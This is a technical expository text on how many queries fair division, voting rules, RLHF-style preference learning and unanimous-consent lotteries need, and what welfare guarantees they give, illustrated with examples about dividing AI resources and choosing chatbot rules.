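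| November 2026 | Farhadi and Hajiaghayi | *n*<sup>12</sup> log *n* | Average |
| November 2026 | Aziz | *n*<sup>6</sup> log *n* | Every run |

The 2026 results are unrefereed preprints. Aziz reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, has verified his main claim. That makes a slip in the reasoning unlikely, but other mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches his claim. He also reports that Mackenzie and Suzuki have since lowered their average to about *n*<sup>5</sup>.

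In each round of Aziz's procedure, one person cuts the leftovers into *n* pieces that she values equally, and the official then trims pieces until everybody can have one without envy. Earlier procedures searched for the right trims by trying different orders of people and pieces, which took exponentially many queries in the worst case. Aziz considers all *n*! ways of matching people to pieces at once and asks queries that are useful for all of them. Each test either finds the right trims or rules out at least half of the remaining matchings. Ten people can be matched to ten pieces in 3,628,800 ways, so about 23 tests are enough, although each takes many queries.

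A polynomial ceiling can still be too high to be practical. For ten people, *n*<sup>6</sup> log *n* is more than two million queries even if the omitted constant is only 1, while the floor is 45. The constants may also be enormous. One step in Mackenzie and Suzuki's original procedure has a ceiling proportional to *n* × *s*<sup>24</sup>, where *s* is 2<sup>20</sup> times the number of people (for four people or more), so the constant includes 2<sup>480</sup>, a number with 145 digits. These theorems settle a long-standing question about how the number of queries grows, but ten ministries can't realistically be expected to answer two million queries about a cluster.

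The shares may also consist of many scattered slots. If each team needs one unbroken block, Walter Stromquist showed in 2008 that no finite procedure can always find an exactly envy-free division for three or more teams. Allowing envy of up to *ε* helps, but only in small groups. According to *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie, 2026), the number of queries grows as a power of log(1/*ε*) for up to five teams, and at least as some power of 1/*ε* for seven or more. It is not yet known which of these applies to six teams.

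### Goods that can't be cut

Servers, licences and places on a training course are indivisible. If the value of one good to a person can depend on which others they get, a full table of that person's values for *m* goods has 2<sup>*m*</sup> − 1 entries (over a million for 20 goods), too many for anybody to fill in. The official may not need the whole table, but for some standards she needs almost as much information.

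Finding the division with the highest welfare is one of these. Suppose A values a server at 8, a training course at 3 and both together at 10, while B values them at 5, 6 and 9. Giving A the server and B the course produces welfare of 14. The official can prove that no division does better by posting what economists call supporting prices, here 6 for the server and 4 for the course. At these prices, the most A can gain is 2, by buying the server, and the most B can gain is 2, by buying the course. The welfare of any division equals people's gains at these prices plus the prices themselves, so it can't exceed 2 + 2 + 10 = 14.

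Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, proved that any exchange of messages that is sure to find a welfare-maximising division also reveals prices that support it. When goods interact, a price for each good may not be enough. The official may need a separate price for every bundle, and different prices for different people.

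The list can be extremely long. Suppose there are 20 goods, and A and B each value any bundle of more than ten goods at 1 and any bundle of fewer than ten at 0. Each has a private list of the bundles of exactly ten that are worth 1. There are 184,756 such bundles, and in the worst case A and B must exchange at least that many bits to find the best division. At a minute per bit, that would take about a year and a half of full-time work, though AI proxies in auctions might take over this work. Plaut and Roughgarden (2017), in *Communication Complexity of Discrete Fair Division*, note a stronger result by Nisan and Segal, that the communication is exponential in the number of goods even for two people whose values show diminishing returns, meaning that a good never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one within it. With unrestricted values, even guaranteeing some fixed fraction of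 the best welfare takes exponential communication.

Fairness can require less communication, but mainly for two people. Plaut and Roughgarden studied how much communication it takes to find a proportional or envy-free division, or to establish that none exists. For two people with diminishing returns, proportionality needs only a polynomial number of bits. Their procedures begin like cut-and-choose. The first person looks for a split in which she would accept either bundle, and the second person picks. If she can't find one, that can also be informative. Suppose she would accept any bundle worth at least half as much to her as the other one. If no split works, then under diminishing returns she must value a single good more than all the others combined, and she only has to name it. Then either the second person accepts everything else, or both insist on the same good and no acceptable division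 exists.

With three or more people, both standards require exponential communication in the worst case. This remains true if values have diminishing returns, if the protocol is randomized, or if the standard is relaxed to a hundredth of its normal requirement. Cut-and-choose relies on each person liking at least one of two bundles at least as much as the other. With three bundles, two people may both insist on the same one.

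The two-person case has exceptions. With diminishing returns, exact envy-freeness takes exponential communication without coin flips, but 99% envy-freeness doesn't. With coin flips, exact envy-freeness takes little communication even for unrestricted values, because two people can test whether two very long lists are identical by exchanging a few random checks. This test doesn't do the same for proportionality when values are unrestricted.

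If values are additive, communication is not a problem, because each person can simply report *m* numbers. Spliddit, a non-profit website for dividing goods, asked users for these numbers.

### Settling for EF1

Accepting a weaker standard also saves queries. The official lines up the 1,024 goods from the start of this section and asks A whether she prefers goods 1 to 512 or goods 513 to 1,024. If she prefers the first half, he next asks her to compare goods 1 to 256 with the rest. If she prefers the second half, he asks her to compare goods 1 to 768 with the rest. Each answer halves the range in which her preference switches from the right-hand side to the left-hand side, so ten answers identify the good *g* at which it switches.

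Let *L* be the goods before *g* and *R* the goods after it. A likes *L* with *g* at least as much as *R*, and *R* with *g* at least as much as *L*. The official asks her which of *L* and *R* she prefers, and adds *g* to the other one. Suppose she prefers *R*, so the bundles are *L* with *g*, and *R*. B picks the bundle he prefers, so he doesn't envy A, who gets the other one. If A gets *L* with *g*, she doesn't envy B. If she gets *R*, she may envy him, but she wouldn't if *g* were removed from his bundle. The search takes ten comparisons, and A's choice between *L* and *R* and B's choice of bundle bring the total to twelve.

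A and B could have reached EF1 by taking turns to pick their favourite remaining good, as Walsh notes, but that would have taken 1,024 picks. The binary search also works without additive values, as long as an extra good never makes a bundle worse. So for two people, weakening envy-freeness to EF1 can reduce an exponential number of questions to a dozen. However, the official learns very little, and the result can be wasteful because A's bundle may be full of goods that B would have valued more.

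With more people, announcing an EF1 division takes far fewer bits than the known ways of finding one. For additive values, there is always an EF1 division in which each person gets a consecutive run of the goods. With ten people and 1,000 goods, describing it takes a little over 110 bits, with about 10 for each of the nine cut points and 22 for the order of the people. Uriel Feige studied this gap in 2025. According to Yamagata and Sumita (2026), in *Witness-Certified Fair Division with Comparison Queries*, his best method for finding an EF1 division under additive values was to have people take turns picking, which takes on the order of *m* log *m* bits, or about 10,000 in this example. Feige found a randomized method that uses far fewer bits, on the order of *n* log *m* on average, for a weaker standard under which each person would reach her proportional share if she received one more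 good. He also proved a lower bound of order *n* log(*m*/*n*) for that standard, which applies to EF1 too because EF1 is stricter.

Two preprints from late 2026 reduced the number of queries needed to find an allocation that satisfies EF1 itself when there are many goods. *Logarithmic Comparison-Query Complexity for EF1 Allocations* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that needs at most order *n*<sup>8</sup> log *m* comparisons for additive values. It builds *n* − 1 bundles that everybody considers roughly balanced, then gradually moves goods from these into an empty last bundle until everybody can have an acceptable one. For a fixed number of people, no procedure can improve on log *m*. *Computing EF1 Allocations with Few Value Queries* (Dupré la Tour and Igarashi, 2026) gives a simpler procedure that needs much less computation. It uses order *n*<sup>5</sup>(log *m*)<sup>2</sup>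 queries, each for the exact value of a bundle.

For ten people and 1,000 goods, though, *n*<sup>8</sup> log *m* is about a billion, while taking turns requires 1,000 picks. The new procedures are guaranteed to require fewer questions than taking turns only when the goods vastly outnumber the people, for example when computing time is divided into millions of slots. *Comparison-Based Fair Division of Indivisible Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 95% of cases on Spliddit involved at most three people, and two or three people already need only order log *m* comparisons. The largest case it mentions had about 1,400 goods and nine people, and taking turns would have required about 156 picks from each person.

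Checking an EF1 division can be harder than finding one. Even when two people have identical additive values, an official may need a number of comparisons proportional to *m* to verify a finished division. Yamagata and Sumita show that verification can be impossible if people may answer either way when two bundles tie. They therefore have the official track one good in each bundle whose removal would end any envy, like *g* in the search above. If everybody has the same values, their method takes order *n* log *n* log(*m*/*n*) comparisons, close to Feige's floor.

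### When answers are noisy

All the counts so far assume that people answer correctly. Answers may be inaccurate, for example when a government questions randomly chosen citizens on its country's behalf, or when a laboratory can only estimate how much a server would speed up its work. *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods via Noisy Queries* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) analyses inaccurate answers for two people with additive values, where each good is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. One query returns both people's values for one good, each with a random error drawn from a bell curve.

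The number of queries needed depends on how much room there is for error. A person's advantage in a division is her value for her own share minus her value for the other's. Let *Δ* be the smaller of the two people's advantages in the division that makes this smaller advantage as large as possible. If *Δ* is large, many divisions are envy-free and rough estimates will find one. If it is close to zero, small errors can lead the official to choose a division that causes envy. Li and colleagues show that the official needs about *m*<sup>2.5</sup>/*Δ*<sup>2</sup> queries, leaving out constants and logarithms, provided that *Δ* is much larger than *m*<sup>1/4</sup>(log *m*)<sup>2</sup>. With 10,000 goods and *Δ* = 2,500, this gives 1,600 queries, so the official can leave most of the goods unexamined. Halving *Δ* quadruples the number. Estimating every good separately and picking the division that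 looks best takes at most about *m*<sup>3</sup>/*Δ*<sup>2</sup> queries, or 160,000 here.

The condition on *Δ* excludes most small problems. Read literally, the formula gives a threshold of about 67 for 100 goods, but *Δ* can never exceed 50, because somebody receives at most half of the goods. The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If the official asks a person the same question twice, that person may repeat the same mistake.

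## Theorems on voting with limited information

An official can give different people different servers or months of computing time, but everyone who uses a chatbot lives with the same rules for it. Suppose 100 people must choose between cautious rules and permissive ones. Fifty-one of them value the cautious rules at 0.51 and the permissive rules at 0.49. The other 49 value the permissive rules at 1 and the cautious rules at 0. A majority vote selects the cautious rules, which have a welfare of about 26, although the permissive rules have a welfare of about 74, roughly 2.8 times as much. As in the neighbours' choice between cash and AI access, the ballots didn't record how strongly people preferred one option to the other.

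The distortion of a voting rule *f* is the worst ratio of this kind that can occur:

*distortion(f) = max (welfare of the best option ÷ welfare of the option that f selects)*

The maximum covers every set of values the voters might have. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006, according to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021). If each person's values for two options sum to 1, as they do here, majority voting has a distortion of 3. At least half of the *n* voters value the winner at 1/2 or more, so its welfare is at least *n*/4. The two options' combined welfare is *n*, so the loser's is at most 3*n*/4.

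### Ranked ballots

With more options, the loss can be much larger. Suppose voters rank *m* options and each voter's values still sum to 1. Under plurality voting, the option with the most first places wins. At least *n*/*m* voters put it first, and each of them values it at 1/*m* or more, so its welfare is at least *n*/*m*<sup>2</sup>. No option's welfare can exceed *n*, so the distortion is at most *m*<sup>2</sup>.

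No deterministic rule (one without a lottery) can improve on that order. Suppose 100 voters rank 12 sets of rules. Ten of the sets get ten first places each, and the other two, P and Q, each come second on 50 ballots. If the voting rule selects P, ten of the voters who put P second may be indifferent between all 12 sets, so that each set is worth 1/12 to them, while the other 40 care only about their favourite. P then has a welfare of 0.83. The 50 voters who put Q second may value it as highly as their favourite, at 1/2. Counting the ten indifferent voters as well, Q has a welfare of 25.8, or 31 times as much. The official can't tell from the ballots that Q is the better choice. Selecting one of the ten favourites is no safer, because its ten supporters may be the indifferent ones. With 100 options, the same construction gives a ratio of about 2,450.

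A lottery reduces the worst case to order √*m*. Craig Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2015 that no lottery based on rankings can do better. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) gives a lottery that achieves this bound. With 100 options, the official draws a shortlist of ten so that, for any option, fewer than a tenth of the voters on average prefer it to everything on the shortlist. She then flips a coin to decide whether to pick at random from the shortlist or from all 100 options.

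The proof divides voters by whether they like something on the shortlist at least as much as the best option. Those who do get, on average, at least a tenth of the best option's value to them from a random pick off the shortlist. The others value the best option at no more than *n*/10 in total, and a random pick from all 100 options has an average welfare of *n*/100, which is a tenth of that. The coin flip halves both guarantees, so the expected welfare is at least a twentieth of the maximum.

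A twentieth is still a poor guarantee, and it holds only on average. A lottery over a model's rules could pick a set that almost everybody dislikes. Kempe (2019) remarks in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* that most organisations are wary of using chance for important decisions. Lotteries are easier to accept when the options are ways to spend money, because the official can turn the probabilities into shares of a budget.

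### Asking how much people care

Rankings can take a lot of work and still leave out what the official most needs to know. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary*, by Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019), treats the choice of question as part of the voting rule. Voters turn their values into short messages, and the official uses the messages to make a decision. *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, by Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, shows how long the messages must be. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each voter has to send about *m*/*d* bits to guarantee a distortion of *d* if the official fixes the questions in advance, but only about *m*/*d*<sup>3</sup> if she can choose them at random.

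For 1,000 options and a distortion of 5, that is 200 bits with fixed questions and 8 with random ones. The omitted factors could multiply these numbers several times. Even so, a complete ranking of 1,000 options takes about 8,530 bits and gives a distortion on the order of √1,000, or about 32, so a voter can send far less information than a ranking contains and get a better guarantee. In the schemes that achieve these guarantees, voters save bits by naming only their top few options and giving a rounded value for each.

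Choosing questions at random helps because no worst case can be designed around questions that aren't known in advance. If the official always asks about the same 200 of 1,000 options, the voters may care only about one of the other 800. If she draws 200 at random and asks every voter about those, there is a one in five chance that they include the best option. When they don't, voters who like many options will probably still like some of the 200 drawn.

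The answers can also be random. Suppose each of the 100 people in the first example casts one vote, choosing each set of rules with a probability equal to its value to them. On average, the cautious rules get 26 votes and the permissive rules get 74, which equal their welfares. Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia used this idea in 2011. With two options, the method takes one bit per person, but the count is reliable only with many voters, and a worst-case bound also has to cover small groups.

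*Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* cautions that people may find it difficult to answer in the formats behind the bit-saving results. A more familiar approach is to have voters rank the options and then answer a few questions about how much they value them. Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues showed that with *m* options, on the order of (log *m*)<sup>2</sup> value queries per voter are enough to keep the distortion below a constant that does not depend on *m*. For 1,000 options, that is on the order of 100 queries per voter, in addition to the full ranking.

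### Opinions as distances

Assuming more about what people want can also give better guarantees. In the metric model, voters and options are points in a space, such as positions on a political spectrum, and the distance between a voter and an option measures how bad that option is for the voter. The official wants the option with the smallest total distance to the voters. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. This rules out most of the extreme examples above.

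In one example, the cautious rules are at 0 on a line and the permissive rules are at 1. Half of the voters are at 1 and the other half are in the middle but lean slightly towards 0, so the vote is tied. If the official picks the cautious rules, the voters' average distance from the outcome is about 0.75, compared with about 0.25 for the permissive rules. No deterministic voting rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below 3. Vasilis Gkatzelis and colleagues proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can guarantee 3 for any number of options.

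Fatih Erdem Kizilkaya and David Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto, with the same guarantee. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option to run out wins. With 1,000 options, each voter sends only about 20 bits, 10 for a favourite and 10 for a veto. But a million voters would need a million successive turns, because each veto depends on the earlier ones.

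Collecting everything in one round requires more information from each voter. Suppose the official asks only for first choices, and all 1,000 options get equal support. Whichever option she picks, the 99.9% of voters who preferred something else may all be in the same place as the other 999 options, with the winner far away and its few supporters halfway between. The voters' total distance to the winner is then 1,999 times their total distance to any other option. Kempe proved that if every voter sends *b* bits about her ranking in a single round, and all voters use the same code, a deterministic rule has a distortion of at least (2*m* − 4)/*b* − 1, where *m* is the number of options. With 1,000 options, guaranteeing a distortion of at most 3 would take at least 499 bits per voter.

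*Tree Plurality Veto* (Chen, Cheng and Wang, preprint, October 2026) avoids this limit by using a few rounds. Everybody first names a favourite, and voters with the same favourite form a group. The groups then merge in batches. In each batch, the voters rank only that batch's candidates, and Plurality Veto picks the one that goes on to the next round. With at most *r* rounds, the distortion is at most 2*r* − 1, because each level of merging adds at most 2.

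| Method, with 1,000 options | Rounds | Highest distortion | Bits from each voter, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, best deterministic rule | 1 | 3 | 8,530 |
| Tree Plurality Veto, two lists of up to 32 options | 3 | 5 | 246 |
| Tree Plurality Veto, three lists of up to 10 options | 4 | 7 | 76 |
| Plurality Veto, one voter at a time | One per voter | 3 | 20 |

Kempe's bound implies that a single round would take at least 333 bits per voter for a distortion of 5 and at least 250 for a distortion of 7. The extra rounds reduce communication because voters don't rank options that have already lost. Ranking ten options on three occasions seems manageable for a public vote on a model's rules, though the guarantee would be weaker if people dropped out between rounds.

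If the official is willing to use a lottery, she needs even less information. Picking a random voter and adopting that person's favourite has an expected distortion below 3. The best known lottery has an expected distortion of about 2.14, and no lottery can achieve less than about 2.11.

All these numbers depend on modelling preferences as distances. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, object that the metric model implies that if one person likes both X and Y, anyone else who likes X must also like Y. That may hold for parties on a left–right scale, but it is less plausible for a chatbot's rules. One person may like X because it allows medical advice and Y because it allows satire, while another wants the medical advice and hates the satire.

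### Stopping when the winner is certain

An official who has already chosen a voting rule may still be able to skip many questions. *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) ranks eleven rules by the number of bits needed in the worst case to find the exact winner. Plurality needs the fewest, and Borda is among the rules that need the most. Under Borda with *m* options, each ballot gives *m* − 1 points to its first choice, *m* − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0.

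Most elections need fewer questions than the worst case. In *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, Shah and Yu (2026) let the official ask any voter for the next option down that voter's ranking, and stop as soon as the remaining answers can't change the result. They measure the ratio of the number of questions asked to the fewest that would have sufficed if the official had known whom to ask. For plurality, this ratio can be as high as 2. Slightly more than half of the voters naming the same option would settle the election, but an official who doesn't know who they are may have to ask nearly everybody.

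Under Borda, the order of the questions can greatly affect how many answers are needed. Suppose 1,001 voters rank 1,000 options. Half of the first 1,000 voters put X first and Y second, and the other half put Y first and X second. The last voter puts X second to last and Y last. After two answers from everyone, only X and Y can still win, and they are tied. If an official kept asking all the voters for their next choice, she would need almost a million answers before the last voter named X. But the first 1,000 voters have already placed both X and Y, so she can question only the last voter and finish with about 3,000 answers in total.

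Shah and Yu turn this into a general pruning method, which stops questioning a voter once she has placed every option that could still win. Their second method guarantees a ratio of order √*m* for Borda, and they prove that no method can get below 3. For rules that always elect the option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes, when one exists, the ratio is of order *m*, so adaptive questions save little in the worst case. On ballots from PrefLib, an online library of preference data, the pruning method did better than its guarantee.

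Stopping a Borda election once the winner is certain takes fewer questions but elects the same option, which may be a bad one. Under Borda, an option that everybody ranks second can win even if it's worth nothing to anyone, so the rule's distortion has no upper limit when each voter's values sum to 1.

### Training a model on comparisons

Companies that train chatbots on people's preferences face the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns to produce responses that score well with a model trained on annotators' choices. Those scores follow the Borda rule. The classic result that this rule has unlimited distortion may not apply here, because it assumes that people always pick the option they value more, even if the difference is tiny. Real choices are less consistent, and the inconsistency gives information about how strongly people prefer one option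 to another.

Gölz and colleagues assume that a user with values *u*(*x*) and *u*(*y*), each between 0 and 1, prefers *x* to *y* with probability

*σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)*

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and *β* measures how reliably choices follow values. Users choose at random if *β* is 0 and almost never pick the worse response if it's very large. If *β* is 5 for the 100 people choosing between cautious and permissive rules, the 51 who barely prefer the cautious rules pick them about 52% of the time, while the other 49 pick the permissive rules more than 99% of the time. The permissive rules therefore win 73% of comparisons, although they would lose a majority vote.

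The correction is incomplete because the curve flattens. With *β* = 5, a value gap of 1 moves a user's choice about 20 times as far from an even chance as a gap of 0.02 does, though it's 50 times as large. Suppose 48 of every 1,000 users value response *a* at 1 and all others at 0, while everybody else values *a* at 0 and all others at 0.02. Every response wins about half of its comparisons, so nothing in the data sets *a* apart, yet its average value is about 2.5 times as high as that of any other. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

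*(β/2) × (1 + e<sup>−β</sup>)/(1 − e<sup>−β</sup>)*

when there are many possible responses. For large *β* this is about *β*/2.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the developer allows, including the one with the highest welfare. A mix that wins only half of its comparisons against the highest-welfare mix can have lower welfare, as with response *a*, but by a factor of at most about *β*/2. RLHF instead scores each response by how it does against the other responses in the data, and the same error can occur twice. Its distortion is at most the square of the formula above, or about 6.4 when *β* = 5, compared with 2.5 for Nash learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate scoring model, has the same distortion as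 RLHF in this analysis.

Developers usually also limit how far training can move a model from a reference model, normally the version they started with. This can make RLHF much worse. Suppose *β* = 10 and there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. One user in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and both *a* and *c* at 0. Everybody else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. Response *c* beats both of the others almost every time, but *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, because a few users prefer *b*. If *c* appears more than 21,000 times as often in the comparison data as *a* or *b*, this slight advantage gives *b* a higher score than *a*. If the reference model also hardly ever produces *c*, so that the limit on training rules *c* out, RLHF moves the model towards *b*, even though the average value of *a* is 500 times that of *b*.

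Gölz and colleagues use an example of this type to prove that the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with *β*. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded for a fixed *β*. Nash learning's guarantee holds in every case.

The example needs comparison data that are very different from the reference model's output. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference matters for RLHF with clipped scores, meaning scores with a cap on their size. Let *B* be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency under the reference model. If no response is more than 1,000 times as common in one as in the other, *B* is about 7. For a representative range of limits on training, the distortion is of order *βB*, apart from logarithmic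 factors. If the data and the reference model match, the distortion is of order *β*, so RLHF is within a constant factor of the best possible method.

| Conditions | Distortion of RLHF for large *β* | Distortion of Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on distance from the reference model | Between *β* and order *β*<sup>2</sup> | About *β*/2 |
| Limit on distance, any comparison data | Can be exponential in *β* or worse | About *β*/2 |
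| Limit on distance, clipped scores, mismatch of at most *B* | Order *βB*, apart from logarithms | About *β*/2 |
| The same, with no mismatch | Order *β* | About *β*/2 |

The two papers, which share Nika Haghtalab as an author, are compatible because the first explicitly left open the case in which the data match the reference model. The subtitle of the second calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and its lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. I think that's fair for a developer who collects comparisons of its own model's responses, but *B* is a bigger concern for one who reuses comparisons of other models' responses.

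Even the best guarantee may be weak, because *β* could be large. If people pick the better response 99% of the time when the gap in value is a tenth of the full scale, *β* is about 46 and Nash learning guarantees only about a twenty-third of the highest welfare. These guarantees are for the worst case, and outcomes for real users may be much better. The theorems also treat each prompt separately and ignore the errors a scoring model makes on responses that nobody compared.

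*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, a preprint from August 2026, gives a different account of where the loss arises. It considers how welfare changes when one source of training comparisons, such as one annotator's answers on one prompt, gets slightly more weight. If the model maximises welfare, no such change affects welfare, to a first approximation. RLHF guarantees only that the effects average out to zero across all sources. More weight on nurses' answers might raise welfare while more weight on students' answers lowered it by the same amount, and nothing in the training process would adjust either weight.

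Asking each person a second question might help more than changing the training method. If two responses each win half of their comparisons, everybody may be indifferent, or people may be split into two camps with strong opposing views. One comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the distribution of preference types. A developer could then maximise total welfare, or a standard that gives more protection to people who would do badly. Response time can also indicate how strongly a person feels, and recording it requires no extra question.

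But the extra information would help only if the developer were willing to act on it. Gölz and colleagues show that if a method gives little or no weight to a response that loses to every other by majority, their lower limit still applies no matter how many comparisons each person makes. In the example with 1,000 users, *a* has the highest welfare but could easily be such a response, since 952 users prefer any other response to it.

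## Theorems on finding an option everyone accepts

An outcome with high welfare can still be unacceptable to some of the people it affects, and in some decisions any one of them can block it. A company may release a model only after its safety, legal and medical reviewers all approve it, and a treaty on sharing computing power binds only the states that sign it. These reviewers and states need only say whether a proposal is acceptable, not how much they value it.

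Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study how many such answers it takes to find a proposal that everybody accepts, or to establish that there is none. There are *n* stakeholders and *m* options, and the official may propose a lottery over the options. For a chatbot, the lottery can be a way of routing traffic, with 90% of requests going to a strong but riskier model and 10% to a more robust one. Stakeholder *i* values option *j* at *u<sub>i</sub>(j)*, between 0 and 1, and has a private minimum *τ<sub>i</sub>*, such as the value of the system already in use. She accepts a lottery with probabilities *x<sub>1</sub>*, …, *x<sub>m</sub>* if

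*x<sub>1</sub>u<sub>i</sub>(1) + x<sub>2</sub>u<sub>i</sub>(2) + … + x<sub>m</sub>u<sub>i</sub>(m) ≥ τ<sub>i</sub>*

Each person compares the lottery only with her own minimum, so the official doesn't need a common scale.

### Three people and three options

In an example from Choo and colleagues, three people consider three options, which could be versions P, Q and R of a chatbot.

| Person | Value of P | Value of Q | Value of R | Minimum | Value of 25% P, 60% Q and 15% R |
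|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

B and C reject P, C rejects Q, and A and B reject R. Yet all three accept the lottery in the last column.

The official can't see this table. To learn C's limit, she first asks about each option by itself, and C accepts only R. She then asks about mixtures of P and R. C accepts 50% R, 25% and 12.5%, but rejects 6.25%, so she keeps halving the gap between the last rejection and the last acceptance. After eight answers about mixtures, she knows that the smallest share of R that C accepts is between 12.1% and 12.5%. Choo and colleagues assume that all values and minimums are multiples of some step *ε*, here 0.1. The smallest share must then be a fraction with a denominator of at most 10, and the only one in that range is 1/8.

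Eight more answers about mixtures of Q and R also put the turning point at 1/8. The lotteries over three options form a triangle, and because C judges a lottery by its average value, a straight line separates those she accepts from those she rejects. The two turning points determine that line, so C accepts a lottery exactly when it gives R at least a 12.5% chance. Learning one person's limit takes 19 queries here. In general, it takes *m* queries about single options and up to *m* − 1 binary searches, each requiring on the order of log(1/*ε*) queries.

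If shares had no smallest step, no finite number of queries would always be enough. Suppose A insists that P get a share of at least *t*, and B insists that P get at most *t*. Then only *t* is acceptable to both, and yes-or-no answers could narrow the range forever without reaching it.

### Learning a limit only after an objection

The official could learn all three limits with 57 queries and then compute a suitable lottery. Under Choo and colleagues' deterministic algorithm, the official instead makes a proposal immediately and finds a person's limit only if that person rejects a proposal. Each proposal gives P the largest share that the known limits allow, then gives Q the largest share still possible.

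The official starts by proposing P alone. A accepts and B refuses, so the official learns B's limit. The best proposal for P is now 37.5% P and 62.5% Q. A accepts again, but C refuses, so the official learns C's limit and proposes 29.7% P, 57.8% Q and 12.5% R. This satisfies B and C by construction, and A accepts. The process takes 43 queries, and A answers only three of them. The official never learns A's limit because A never refuses a proposal.

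This lottery differs from the one in the table because many lotteries are acceptable, and which one the algorithm picks depends on the order in which the official lists the options. If she lists Q first, the result is 12.5% P, 75% Q and 12.5% R. B's value then rises from 0.70 to 0.84, while A's falls from 0.67 to 0.60, the minimum she will accept. Requiring everyone's consent protects their minimums, but the arbitrary order of the list determines who gets more.

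### How many queries it takes

| Method | Queries, leaving out constant factors | Limits the official learns |
|---|---|---|
| Learn every limit first | *nm* log(1/*ε*) | All *n* |
| Learn a limit after an objection | *n*<sup>2</sup> + *nm* log(1/*ε*) | At most *n* |
| Random sampling, on average | *nm* log *n* + min(*n*, *m*<sup>3</sup> log *n*) × *m* log(1/*ε*) | About min(*n*, *m*<sup>3</sup> log *n*) |
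| Floor for any method that is always correct | *n* − min(*n*, *m*) + (min(*n*, *m*) − 1) log(1/*ε*) | – |

In the worst case, waiting for objections takes more queries than learning every limit first. Everyone objects at some point, so the official learns all the limits anyway and has also put a series of failed proposals to the others. The method saves queries when few people object.

The randomised method works because the limits of a few people always determine the result. If no lottery satisfies everybody, some group of at most *m* people has incompatible limits. If a suitable lottery exists, the limits of at most *m* − 1 people determine which one the official selects, as B's and C's did above. In each round, the official learns the limits of a small random sample, computes a lottery that satisfies them and asks everybody whether they accept it. People who reject it become more likely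 to enter the next sample. At least one of the people whose limits determine the result rejects each failed proposal, so these people soon enter the sample.

With a million people and five options, the official would learn the limits of about 1,700 people, if the omitted constant is 1. Everybody would also vote on about 70 proposals. With *ε* = 0.1, learning everybody's limit takes at most 37 queries per person, so random sampling could need more queries in total. Its maximum number of queries is lower only if the official needs very fine precision. Even so, the 70 votes might be easier to organise, because everybody votes on the same proposals, whereas in a binary search each person answers a different series of questions.

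When people greatly outnumber options, finding one that everyone accepts takes at least roughly one query per person, because anyone might be the one who objects. Choo and colleagues also show that a single person may have to answer on the order of *m* queries. If she would accept only one option, and only if it is certain to be chosen, each proposal she rejects rules out at most one possibility. The method is therefore impractical for choosing among all versions of a rulebook with 20 yes-or-no clauses, because there are more than a million versions.

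A good guess about who will object can save many queries. An official might know from past reviews that the safety team is usually the hardest to satisfy, and ask it first. If she learns *R* people's limits, she needs at most on the order of *R* × (*n* + *m* log(1/*ε*)) queries. With a million people, the maximum is about a million queries if *R* is 1 and 20 million if *R* is 20. In the three-person example, asking A last saves only two of the 43 queries, because the official has to learn B's and C's limits either way.

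The official could also guess a lottery. If everybody accepts it, she can stop after *n* queries, and if somebody doesn't, she can start that person's binary searches near the proportions she guessed. A bad guess doesn't raise the order of the upper bound on the number of queries. But even a perfect guess about who will object doesn't reduce the lower bound, because she can't rely on it without checking.

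### Truthful answers and a fixed menu

Choo and colleagues set incentives aside, so in their model C never bluffs about her minimum to get a larger share for R. They also assume that nobody makes a mistake. A mistake could be serious, because the deterministic algorithm doesn't question people again once it has learned their limits, and B and C never see the final lottery. An official should use two more queries to ask them about it.

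The model also assumes that people judge a lottery by its average value, so somebody who values Q above her minimum would accept a lottery with a small enough chance of P and a large enough chance of Q. Somebody who is delighted with Q but refuses even a tiny chance of P doesn't fit this assumption.

The lottery's effect on C also depends on how the company runs it. If the company divides traffic among the versions, C can count on R handling 12.5% of requests. If it instead draws one version at random and uses it for everything, there is an 87.5% chance that C will get P or Q, both of which she rejects. She would then have good reason to withdraw her consent.

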